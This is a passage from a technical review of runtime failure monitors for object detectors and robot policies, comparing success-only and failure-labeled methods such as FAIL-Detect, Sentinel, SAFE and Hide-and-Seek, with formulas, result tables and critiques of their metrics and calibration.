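They tested the monitors on ordinary photographs from COCO, the collection YOLOv8 was trained on, and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

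| Monitor | Reference for fitting | AUROC, ordinary photographs | AUROC, unfamiliar images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGFP | Labeled safe and unsafe images | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Nearest neighbors (KNN) | Safe images only | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| Feature residual (ViM) | Safe images only | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| Feature correlations (GRAM) | Safe images only | 0.525 | 0.524 |

On ordinary photographs, the success-only monitors perform close to chance. A likely reason is that the network misses many people in familiar scenes. The test photographs contain four people on average, and the network can easily overlook someone in an ordinary image of a crowded street. Two of the three success-only monitors do better on unfamiliar images, where Zimmermann and colleagues say novelty and failure are more closely related.

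KGFP's practical advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar images. In the ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 finds 64.3% of the people without a monitor. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it finds 84.5% of the people in images that KGFP accepts, and at most 65.5% in images that any of the three success-only monitors accepts. On unfamiliar images, with the same thresholds, it finds an average of 34.2% of the people with KGFP, 32.8% with nearest neighbors and 29.1% without a monitor. Both nearest neighbors and ViM beat KGFP on sketches. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for new kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this.

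KGFP also has more information about each image, so labels do not explain the whole difference. On ordinary photographs, a labeled monitor that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%, compared with 65.2% for a success-only monitor on the same features. A labeled monitor with both sets of features and a more conventional final stage reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining labels with both sets of features. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test a success-only monitor on the combined features, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on labels.

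### Softmax confidence as a rival

Any monitor for a classifier also has to be compared with the classifier's own confidence. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a wide range of scores on six image datasets and found that none beat softmax confidence across all realistic sources of error. Novelty scores did best only when the new images were very different from the training data.

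For example, they tested a network on CIFAR-100 after leaving some subclasses out of its training, which is like showing an animal classifier an unfamiliar breed. Averaged over all thresholds, 7.0% of accepted predictions were wrong with softmax confidence and 15.8% with Mahalanobis distance. When they instead added images of different classes from another dataset, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, with 22.2% wrong against 25.5% for softmax confidence.

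*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a later benchmark of 22 scores, had similar results. Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images in both network designs tested. The best scores for finding new images depended on the network and on how different those images were from the familiar ones.

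*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why different scores work better for detecting novel inputs and for detecting errors. A photograph that contains several objects can make a classifier uncertain even though it is a typical training image. The low confidence then wrongly suggests that the image is novel, though it is still a reasonable warning of error. Distance from the training data can also mislead, because a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks can classify them without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues showed such a network dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

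A success-only reference can still improve a monitor that uses softmax confidence. The monitor in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) measures each image's distance from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, using only the part of the features that varies least across the training set. It then combines this distance with softmax confidence. The combination matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were largest where confidence was unreliable, but for two versions of the same network they averaged only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points. Although the distance uses only successes, Shin and Kim chose its weight in the combination by measuring how well it separated correct from incorrect predictions, which requires labeled errors.

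### From single images to episodes

Leaving failures out of the reference removes errors more precisely for images than for episodes, because a misclassified image is a single error with its own label. Removing a failed episode may also remove many good steps, such as the airline agent correctly looking up the customer before the mistaken transfer. Mistakes that the system later corrected may also stay in the reference as normal behavior, because the episode succeeded. Guérin and colleagues lost only 0.25% of their training images, while removing the failures from the airline agent's main test set would leave only 64 of 660 runs.

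A classifier's answer does not affect which image comes next, so its errors cannot create novelty the way a dropped towel does. The poor results of novelty scores on familiar photographs therefore don't show how well the scores would detect a robot's failure once it is under way. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier caution that their findings may not apply to changes that develop over time.

Repeated checks also make false alarms accumulate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of images would flag at least one image in 63% of successful 100-image episodes if the errors were independent. Consecutive camera images are similar, so the real rate would usually be lower, but a builder can only find it by calibrating on whole episodes. Tests on single images also don't measure how early an alarm comes, and a robot's operator needs it while there is still time to intervene.

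## Robot arms: monitors fitted on successful episodes only

A robot's mistakes change what its cameras record next, so a monitor fitted only on successful episodes may be able to detect a failure in progress. Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, the system behind the towel monitor, to test how well this works.

Of the nine scores compared, logpZO and random network distillation (RND) did best overall. Both rely on a neural network that is accurate only on inputs like its training data.

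### Two scores fitted on demonstrations

logpZO is the towel monitor's score, the squared distance from the center of the noise. The network behind it is a flow-matching model, which learns to move points from one distribution to another. An observation O is a list of numbers that encodes the current camera images and arm positions, 4,176 of them in the towel task. For each training example, the builder draws noise Z of the same length from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, and mixes the two:

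O_s = O + s(Z − O)

At s = 0 the mixture is the observation itself, and at s = 1 it is pure noise. The network f receives the mixture and s, and learns to output Z − O, the direction from the observation to the noise. During an episode, the monitor takes a single full step from each new observation and measures how far from zero it lands:

Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖²

Xu and colleagues interpret the score as a likelihood, but there is also a more direct explanation for why it works. At s = 0 the input does not contain Z, so the network's best output is the average of Z − O. The noise averages zero, so this average is −O, and a familiar observation gets a score near zero. For an unfamiliar observation, which the network was not trained on, the output can differ from −O, and the score is the square of that difference.

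RND measures a similar error. The builder creates a "target" network with random weights and never trains it, then trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the demonstrations. The score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small on inputs like those in the demonstrations and usually larger on others. Researchers first proposed RND for reinforcement learning, to help agents explore unfamiliar situations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, which uses RND as one of two warning signals for robots.

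Neither score refers to the task's goal. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

A score that is normal while the gripper closes on an object might be alarming while the arm is at rest. A constant threshold has to sit above the highest normal peak, so it can miss a smaller rise at a quiet moment. FAIL-Detect instead uses a threshold that varies with the time step t:

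1. Split the successful calibration episodes into two groups. The flat-towel monitor used groups of 7 and 23.
2. Average the scores of the first group at each time step. This gives a mean curve, μ(t).
3. For each episode in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds μ(t) at any step.
4. Choose a width h that 95% of these largest excesses stay below, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds μ(t) + h.

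(The paper's appendix prints the subtraction in step 3 in reverse, which would measure how far scores fall below the mean.) In some tasks, the width also varies over time, so the threshold is looser where successful episodes differ more from each other.

Step 3 keeps false alarms from accumulating. It uses the worst moment of each episode, so the 5% target applies to the whole episode, however many times the monitor checks it.

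The small number of hardware episodes weakens the guarantee. With 23 episodes in the second group, the conformal rule picks position 23 (24 × 0.95 = 22.8, rounded up), so the most unusual success alone sets the width. Some of the hardware thresholds used second groups of 16, 13 or 10, below the minimum of 19 for a 5% target. With 10, even a threshold at the largest excess guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a later failure detector with the same kind of threshold, describes its false-alarm level as approximate because it uses the plain percentile without the conformal correction for sample size.

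A time-varying threshold also assumes that the robot reaches each stage of the task at about the same time in every episode. If the robot hesitates for a few seconds before the second fold, the monitor compares the score for a half-folded towel with scores for finished ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) uses a constant threshold because new conditions often change how fast a robot works.

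### Results in simulation

The simulated tasks were to put a square nut on a rod (Square), move a can between bins (Can), pass a hammer from one arm to the other (Transport) and assemble a small frame (Toolhang). In half of the tests, the camera jumped up 10 cm partway through the episode, as if someone had bumped it. The thresholds came only from successful episodes with the camera in its usual place.

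Counting only the best score in each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An operator who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping from the gripper or both arms dropping the hammer. FAIL-Detect therefore mostly detects failures already under way, and there is little evidence that it predicts them before anything has gone wrong.

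In Xu and colleagues' simulations, logpZO came first most often, in 9 of 16 cases according to a figure caption and 10 according to the text. Both give RND 2 wins and STAC, an earlier score, 4. These add up to 16 if logpZO won 10, but 9 could also be right if another score won the remaining case.

What the 16 cases measure matters more than the missing win. They consist of four tasks, with and without the camera shift, each judged by balanced accuracy and by a "weighted accuracy". With q as the failure rate, the second measure is

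weighted accuracy = (1 − q) × recall + q × (share of successes left unflagged)

The formula weights successes and failures in the reverse of their true proportions, although the paper presents it as reflecting them. When 98% of episodes succeed, recall gets 98% of the weight, so a monitor that flagged every episode would score 0.98. The table uses the formula to estimate recall from the published figures for RND without the camera shift, assuming that RND left 95% of successes unflagged, as intended.

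| Task | Policy's success rate | RND, weighted accuracy | Flagging everything, weighted accuracy | RND, estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 98% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 90% |
| Transport | 85% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Square | 90% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 65% |
| Toolhang | 77% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 21% |

Under this measure, flagging everything would have beaten RND on all four tasks. The more informative figure is estimated recall, which shows that RND caught most failures on three tasks but only about a fifth on Toolhang. Even if RND had flagged 20% of successes, the Toolhang estimate would rise only to 25%. One plausible reason is that failures are hard to see on Toolhang, which demands the most precision, because a piece a few millimeters out of place looks much like one in the right place.

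*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for logpZO and RND on Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The conditions matched the training data, but the policy failed 80% of the time. Neither score had a balanced accuracy above 0.55.

### Successes flagged in new settings

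Thresholds set under familiar conditions still worked in simulation after the camera moved, but they often failed on the real robot in two new settings. The first was the crumpled towel beside a blue spatula. The second came from another task, in which one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill and puts the towel back. Xu and colleagues replaced the usual white towel in this task with a green one, and the success rate of one of their two policies fell from 82% to 52%.

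When thresholds were set using only successful episodes from familiar settings, most of the scores performed worse in the new settings. In some cases this was because they flagged most episodes, successful or not, and sometimes they flagged nearly every successful one. A monitor that does this has a recall near 100% and a balanced accuracy near 50%, and its alarms indicate little more than a change of setting.

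The spatula may explain the high scores. It lay on the table from the start, and logpZO scores what the cameras record, so an unfamiliar object in view could raise the score at every step, however well the arms moved. Xu and colleagues instead emphasize the robot's poor performance. Their real robot was more sensitive to the changes than the simulated ones were to the camera bump, and its successes in new settings were often slow or jittery. Both causes could have contributed.

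To fix this, they calibrated a separate threshold for each setting, using successes from that setting. The score stayed the same, but the mean curve and the width now reflected successful folding beside a spatula. This improved performance on the hardware tasks, although the tests were small. Calibration used 17 of the 29 successes with the crumpled towel, leaving 12 successes and 8 failures for testing, so each false alarm raised the false-alarm rate by about 8 percentage points. The flat towel gave even less evidence about recall, because only two attempts had failed.

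Calibrating a threshold for each setting also removes part of the appeal of success-only monitoring. For each new setting, someone has to let the robot work without a reliable monitor and check which attempts succeeded. The operator also has to know which setting the robot is in, since a threshold loose enough for crumpled towels may miss failures with flat ones. If something changes unexpectedly, such as a spatula being left on the table overnight, the operator has only the threshold calibrated for the familiar setting.

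Römer and colleagues tested how well thresholds set on familiar successes work in such cases. They fitted logpZO and RND on the policies' training data and set constant thresholds from 10 to 20 familiar successes per task, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 10%. On a real robot, they added new objects such as fruit or a pan to the background, and the robot still succeeded in 85 of 152 attempts.

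| Test | logpZO, false-alarm rate | RND, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all three environments | 42% | 46% |
| Real robot, new background objects | 51% | 60% |
| Simulated household tasks, camera moved | 68% | 78% |

With the camera moved, both scores caught nearly every failure but also flagged most of the successes. So the good results Xu and colleagues got after a 10 cm camera shift don't hold for camera changes in general. The different policies and the constant thresholds may explain some of the gap, but the pattern is the same as with the spatula.

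Römer and colleagues conclude that a change in the robot's observations is not by itself a reliable sign of failure. Their score measures how much two separately trained copies of the policy differ in the movements they propose. If both copies propose the same movement despite a pan in the background, the score stays low. The score needs no failure data. Its average false-alarm rate was 19%, still about twice the target. A different score can therefore reduce false alarms without any change to the reference data.

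Entirely new tasks are even harder. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that a common type of constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks.

### Whether a clumsy success is a failure

Xu and colleagues suggest that the slow and jittery successes should perhaps count as failures. If so, the monitor flagged them correctly, and its false-alarm rate in new settings is lower than it appears.

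The suggestion is reasonable within limits. The benchmark's success criteria cover only the final state: the towel is in the corner, or the spill is gone and the towel is back in place. These criteria can easily be too weak for a real operator. A factory that needs a folded towel every minute would reject a fold that took three minutes, and a hospital would not want a robot that jerks while carrying a glass.

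A stricter criterion for success is fair if the operator could apply it without the monitor. The operator would have to choose a time limit or a measure of smoothness before looking at the monitor's scores, and apply it to every episode. Some flat-towel attempts that the monitor didn't flag might then also count as failures, which would lower its recall.

Redefining failure is circular if an episode counts as a failure because the monitor gave it a high score. Suppose a monitor flags all 50 attempts with the crumpled towel, and 29 of them succeeded. Its precision is 42%. Relabeling those 29 successes as failures would raise it to 100%, and the same step would give perfect precision even to a monitor that outputs random numbers. If the operator had instead set a time limit in advance, and 12 of the 29 successes had exceeded it, 33 of the flagged attempts would count as failures. Precision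 would be 66%, and the other 17 alarms would still be false.

Xu and colleagues count the flagged successes as false alarms and list them as a limitation, so the suggestion does not inflate their figures. It remains untested, but one way to test it would be to compare smooth and clumsy successes beside the same spatula. The monitor would be responding to the quality of the movement if only the clumsy ones scored high, and to the scene if both did.

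The suggestion that slow, jittery successes are really failures also conflicts with setting-specific calibration. That remedy treats successes from the new setting as normal and raises the threshold to accommodate them. If the slow, jittery ones are really failures, the monitor will stop flagging clumsy movement. An operator has to decide whether to count such episodes as successes before collecting the calibration data.

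### Sentinel and confident mistakes

Agia, Sinha and colleagues tried to avoid confusing novelty with failure in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), the year before FAIL-Detect. Their monitor, Sentinel, looks at the robot's plans instead of its surroundings. It also calibrates its threshold on successful episodes only.

The policies in both projects plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the second half of one plan covers the same period as the first half of the next. Because the policy is partly random, two individual plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. To compute its consistency score, STAC, Sentinel therefore samples many plans each time and measures the statistical distance between consecutive sets over the steps they share. The distance is large if,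 for example, the robot plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then, when it plans again, on the right. Sentinel adds up these distances over the episode and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals from past successful episodes.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots close a box. Agia and colleagues used this task to compare STAC with monitors that measure how similar the robots' observations are to those in past successes. They tested the monitors with familiar boxes, where the policy succeeded 91% of the time, and with boxes of new sizes, where it succeeded 41% of the time.

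| Monitor | Recall, new boxes | Successes left unflagged, familiar boxes | Successes left unflagged, new boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation similarity (three versions) | 100% | 95–98% | 0% |
| STAC | 99% | 94% | 93% |

The similarity monitors flagged every success with a new box, much as FAIL-Detect's scores flagged successes beside the spatula. Averaging over both kinds of box hides this problem, because about 70% of successes overall went unflagged. The monitors did perform well on the Push-T task, where the new conditions were blocks of different sizes, because unfamiliar states there happened to coincide with failure.

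STAC's total can only grow, so a slow success may cross the threshold just by lasting longer, and alarms tend to come late. When Xu and colleagues ran it on the nut task, the average alarm came after 352 steps, although a successful episode took only 151. With their time-varying threshold, the average alarm came after 119 steps. Across all four simulated tasks, with and without the camera shift, the new threshold made the alarms earlier in all eight cases but raised the weighted accuracy in only five. STAC is also slow, because it samples 256 plans at each step. That took 1.45 seconds in their tests, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, and they left STAC out of the hardware experiments.

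The more basic problem is that a policy can be consistently wrong. A robot that steadily carries an object to the wrong place, or stops moving, produces consistent plans. STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where most were of this kind. Lowering the threshold would help little, since these episodes can be as consistent as successful ones.

Agia and colleagues therefore added a second monitor, a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. They used GPT-4o for one task and Claude for another. The prompt describes the task and includes the elapsed time and the time limit, because a slow robot and a stuck one can look the same for a while. This is a fair way to treat slowness, because the time limit is part of the task and the monitor's score doesn't affect it. The model needed video to assess progress. When given a single image, GPT-4o flagged every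 episode in the box task.

Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does. On the confident failures, this increased recall from 44% to 93% and added 7 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. On a real robot that pushes a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successes. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, so Agia and colleagues rely on STAC for erratic movements that need a quick stop and on the vision-language model for slower failures.

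The vision-language model compares the robot's behavior with a written description of the task instead of with past episodes, so it can avoid flagging an unfamiliar scene but still flag a familiar-looking movement that puts the object in the wrong place. But its errors have no conformal bound, and the combined false-alarm rate can exceed STAC's 5% target. Sentinel also does not guarantee that it will catch any particular share of failures, because its calibration data contain only successes.

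## Robot arms: monitors trained on labeled failures as well

False alarms on successful but unfamiliar attempts are a constant problem for robots that run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), because users can ask for tasks the model was not trained on. A VLA is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE*, VLAs succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at unseen ones. The paper argues that unseen tasks "should not be simply treated as failures", and a monitor that flagged every attempt at an unseen task would be wrong 30–60% of the time.

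SAFE instead trains a small network on successes and failures from several tasks, on the theory that failures look alike across tasks. In a two-dimensional map of the internal features of π₀-FAST, one of the VLAs tested, failed episodes from different tasks gathered in the same region. In one failed episode, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. π₀-FAST mostly failed in one way, by moving its arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA usually failed by freezing or shaking, and its failed episodes formed several small clusters.

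### SAFE's two scores

At each time step t, SAFE takes a list of numbers e_t from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA converts them into a movement. It comes in two versions. In SAFE-MLP, a two-layer network g converts e_t into one number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the running total:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

The training loss is the sum of (t − s_t) over all steps of a failed episode and the sum of s_t over all steps of a successful one. Minimizing this loss pushes the output at every step toward 1 in failed episodes and toward 0 in successful ones.

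SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to produce a score s_t between 0 and 1 at each step t. The loss is −log(s_t) for each step of a failed episode and −log(1 − s_t) for each step of a successful one. If 70% of the training steps with a certain history belong to failed episodes, a score of 0.7 minimizes this loss. The score therefore estimates P(F | x), the probability of failure given the behavior so far, although SAFE-LSTM weights failure and success as if they were equally common.

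Both versions use the same kind of time-varying conformal threshold as FAIL-Detect, set from successful episodes of the seen tasks.

### Results on seen and unseen tasks

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, and SimplerEnv, which has four tasks for each of two robots. In each test, the researchers held out some tasks entirely. LIBERO stops an episode when the robot succeeds but lets failures run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would look perfect. To prevent this, the researchers cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the AUROC.

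| Score | Data used for fitting | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | Successes and failures | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE-LSTM | Successes and failures | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbors (cosine distance) | Successes and failures | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| logpZO | Successes and failures | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| RND | Successes and failures | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | None | 0.713 | 0.708 |

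On seen tasks, the better SAFE network beats nearest neighbors by only one percentage point. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP leads by four points, but most of that comes from SimplerEnv, where it leads by 13.5. Across the three VLAs tested on LIBERO-10, its lead averages about one point, and nearest neighbors do better with π₀-FAST. The SimplerEnv result is also based on the fewest unseen tasks, since each test held out only one task per robot.

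Results on a real robot arm were weaker. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE-MLP's AUROC was 0.868 on seen tasks but 0.642 on unseen ones, and logpZO's fell from 0.644 to 0.522. They suggest that these tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

Because there were equal numbers of successes and failures, a monitor also couldn't improve its predictions by learning which tasks were hard, as it could in simulation. SAFE-MLP detected 40% of π₀-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first time step, when the robot had barely moved and the score could depend on little except the instruction and the starting scene. An operator may want to know at the start that an attempt is likely to fail, but predicting this is different from detecting that something has gone wrong.

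When SAFE's thresholds were set on seen tasks, its false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was close to the target in two of the five combinations of VLA and task set, and above it in the other three.

### Distance to successes minus distance to failures

Nearest neighbors, logpZO and RND are usually success-only scores. SAFE gave them failures as well, by computing each score once against features from successful episodes and once against features from failed ones, then subtracting:

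score = d(e, successes) − d(e, failures)

Some invented distances show what the subtraction does.

| Current step | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, going well | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Familiar task, failing in a familiar way | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| New task, going well | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| New kind of failure | 20 | 21 | −1 |

A monitor that used only the distance to successes would rate the new task as far more alarming than the familiar failure. Subtracting the distance to failures corrects this, because the new task is far from both sets and the two distances nearly cancel. The new kind of failure is also far from both sets, so the monitor misses it.

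The difference is a rough version of the likelihood ratio p(x | F) / p(x | S), which a success-only reference cannot estimate. In D dimensions, the density of a set of points around x is roughly proportional to 1/r^D, where r is the distance from x to its nearest neighbor in the set. If r_S is the distance to the nearest success and r_F the distance to the nearest failure, then

log [p(x | F) / p(x | S)] ≈ D × (log r_S − log r_F) + constant

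Subtracting plain distances instead of their logarithms can rank some episodes differently, but it still makes the same comparison. The match is closer for Mahalanobis distance, because if successes and failures each follow a bell-shaped distribution, half the difference between the squared distances equals the log of the likelihood ratio plus a constant.

SAFE's table therefore compares several ways of using labeled failures, but it doesn't test whether they help. That would require running the same distance on the same features with and without the second term. The last row suggests that labels alone don't guarantee a better monitor. The method in that row computes its score from variation among sampled actions, without reference data, yet its result on unseen tasks is within 0.002 of logpZO's.

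### Normal steps inside failed episodes

A robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and then miss the bowl. SAFE labels every step of that episode as a failure, including the correct grasp. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as label noise and proposes a training method to avoid it.

The label is correct as a forecast, since the episode did fail. If equally good grasps also appear in successful episodes, SAFE-LSTM will learn an intermediate score for them, which is the right forecast. But the label is wrong as a description of the current step, and a network trained on a few hundred episodes may learn little from the few steps that matter. The wrong labels especially affect SAFE-MLP, because it gives the most weight to early steps, which are the most likely to be normal. Its first output is part of every later total, so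 the first step of a 100-step episode has 100 times as much influence on the loss as the last.

Hide-and-Seek, the monitor that Park and colleagues built, also needs only one label per episode. It assumes that at least one step of a failed episode looks worse than anything in a successful one, and trains a small recurrent network with two losses. The first compares the highest score in a failed episode with the highest score in a successful one:

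loss 1 = max(0, m₁ − highest failed score + highest successful score)

Here m₁ is a margin, the gap that training tries to create. Suppose the scores in a failed episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and a successful episode peaks at 0.3 when the robot briefly hesitates. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. Training raises the 0.9 and lowers the 0.3. This loss does not directly change the scores of the good steps at the start of the failed episode.

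The second loss applies only within failed episodes. It takes the largest jump in the score as the moment the failure began, then compares the average score before and after:

loss 2 = max(0, m₂ − average score from the jump onward + average score before it)

In the example, the score jumps at the fourth step. The averages, 0.85 and 0.13, differ by more than a margin of 0.5, so the loss is zero. The second loss is useful only after the first has partly shaped the scores. When Park and colleagues trained with the second loss alone, balanced accuracy was about 0.6.

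Hide-and-Seek was tested in simulation and on a real arm that moved cubes and kitchen items. Each cell below gives balanced accuracy on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks.

| VLA and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Nearest neighbors | logpZO | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.52 |
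| π₀.₅, VLABench | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, cubes | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen items | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.62 |

Hide-and-Seek was best on unseen tasks in every row, although nearest neighbors almost tied it on VLABench. Some novelty scores were close to chance on unseen tasks, and Mahalanobis distance also fell to 0.51 with OpenVLA. These results are weak evidence against success-only monitoring because, according to the paper's appendix, these scores also subtract the distance to failures from the distance to successes. The noisy labels may even have hurt them. The set of "failed" features includes every good grasp that came before a failure, so a normal step can have close neighbors in both sets, and the difference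 then gives the monitor little information. Park and colleagues did not test a success-only version, which might have done better or worse.

The gain from handling labels more carefully is also smaller than Hide-and-Seek's main comparison suggests. Retraining its network with the episode's label on every step lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π₀, to roughly 0.65 and 0.70. SAFE-MLP also labels every step this way, yet it averages 0.80 and 0.84 on the same tasks. Much of the drop must therefore come from something other than the labels, and Hide-and-Seek's lead of four to five points over SAFE-MLP is a fairer estimate of the improvement.

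The inferred start of failure was accurate on average. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mark on video when failure began. With OpenVLA, the marked start came 40% of the way through failed episodes, and the jump came at 42%. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came slightly before the marked start, while SAFE-MLP's came late by 27% of an episode on OpenVLA's unseen tasks. SAFE-MLP's running total takes time to build up, and failed LIBERO episodes last longer than successful ones, so some of its alarms may reflect only the length of the episode.

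Another experiment suggests that Hide-and-Seek's score reflects the robot's actions as well as the scene. Park and colleagues had π₀ propose several movements at each decision, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest score. The proposals were all based on one camera image, so their scores could differ only because of the planned movements. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

*FailureSpot* (2026) gets approximate labels for individual moments from the size of the robot's actions and how much they repeat. A robot that keeps making the same unsuccessful grasp, for example, produces very similar actions. Training on these signals alone worked much better for π₀-FAST than for π₀ or OpenVLA, which tend to fail in different ways.

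### Warning signs when the camera image changes

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the images. They ran OpenVLA 100 times on five LIBERO-10 tasks with normal images, then 100 times each with a black rectangle over part of the image, a shifted image, and altered colors. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

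They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, it separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When they applied it to shifted images without retraining, the AUROC fell to 0.689. A score based on how much OpenVLA's actions varied under small image changes had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing.

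The 0.972 overstates how well the classifier would do on new episodes, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. It also measures something different from SAFE's AUROC, because Mahato and Ren ranked steps within failed episodes, so a classifier that only recognized the late stages of a task could score well. The result for shifted images is more informative because it shows that the classifier did not merely detect the black rectangle, although Mahato and Ren note that it may have learned to detect poor image quality or progress through the task.

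The policy had no failures in the episodes with altered colors, so AUROC is undefined for them. If this result is correct, it is a clear case of novelty without failure. But the same policy failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal images, and there is no obvious reason why altered colors would prevent failures, so the result may be a recording error.

Despite its good ranking, the classifier raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per episode with a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on normal images. Some warnings may have been justified, since the robot often failed even with normal images. But the threshold was based on individual steps instead of whole episodes, so false alarms could accumulate over an episode.

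A builder can also collect labels under the expected changes. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, ran the robot again, and included the new successes and failures in SAFE's training and calibration data. On a real robot running π₀, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over a range of thresholds. Flagging every episode would have scored higher, at 0.73, because more than half of the episodes failed and F1 gives no credit for leaving successes unflagged. With π₀-FAST, the extra labels raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for flagging everything.

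### How many failures a builder needs

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on labeled failures, much as Xu and colleagues do, because some kinds of failure may be unknown until they happen and collecting examples is "costly and potentially unsafe". They agree that novelty alone is not enough, but they build their monitor without any examples of failure.

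Builders don't have to stage failures if the robot already fails often during ordinary testing. All the failures in Park and colleagues' real-robot data arose that way. They trained each real-robot monitor on only 72 episodes, about 28 of which would be failures if the training split had the same proportion of failures as the full dataset. Builders also don't need a complete list of failures if different ones share recognizable features, as SAFE's map of π₀-FAST suggests.

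But both papers held out tasks, not kinds of failure. A robot can freeze or drop things on a new task just as it does on an old one, so a monitor that works on unseen tasks may still miss a failure unlike any in its training data. The objection about unknown failures stands until someone tests it, for example by training a monitor on every failure except dropped objects and then measuring its recall on drops.

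Labeled failures also become harder to collect as robots improve. A robot that fails 40% of the time produces 30 failures in about 75 attempts, while one that fails 2% of the time needs about 1,500. SAFE left out one simulated task because the robot succeeded 98% of the time. A new version of the policy can also make old examples unusable, since its internal features may differ, so SAFE trained separate monitors for two versions of π₀. Simulated episodes can replace some of the real ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that training in simulation and calibrating on real episodes worked better than using real episodes for both.

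Some builders use outcome labels to change the policy instead of training a separate monitor. *CalVLA* (2026) trains a VLA so that its confidence in an action reflects whether the task will succeed. The resulting confidence separated failures from successes better than several methods that left the VLA unchanged, but not clearly better than a linear classifier on the VLA's features. The VLA's average success rate also fell.

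### Whether the labels are right

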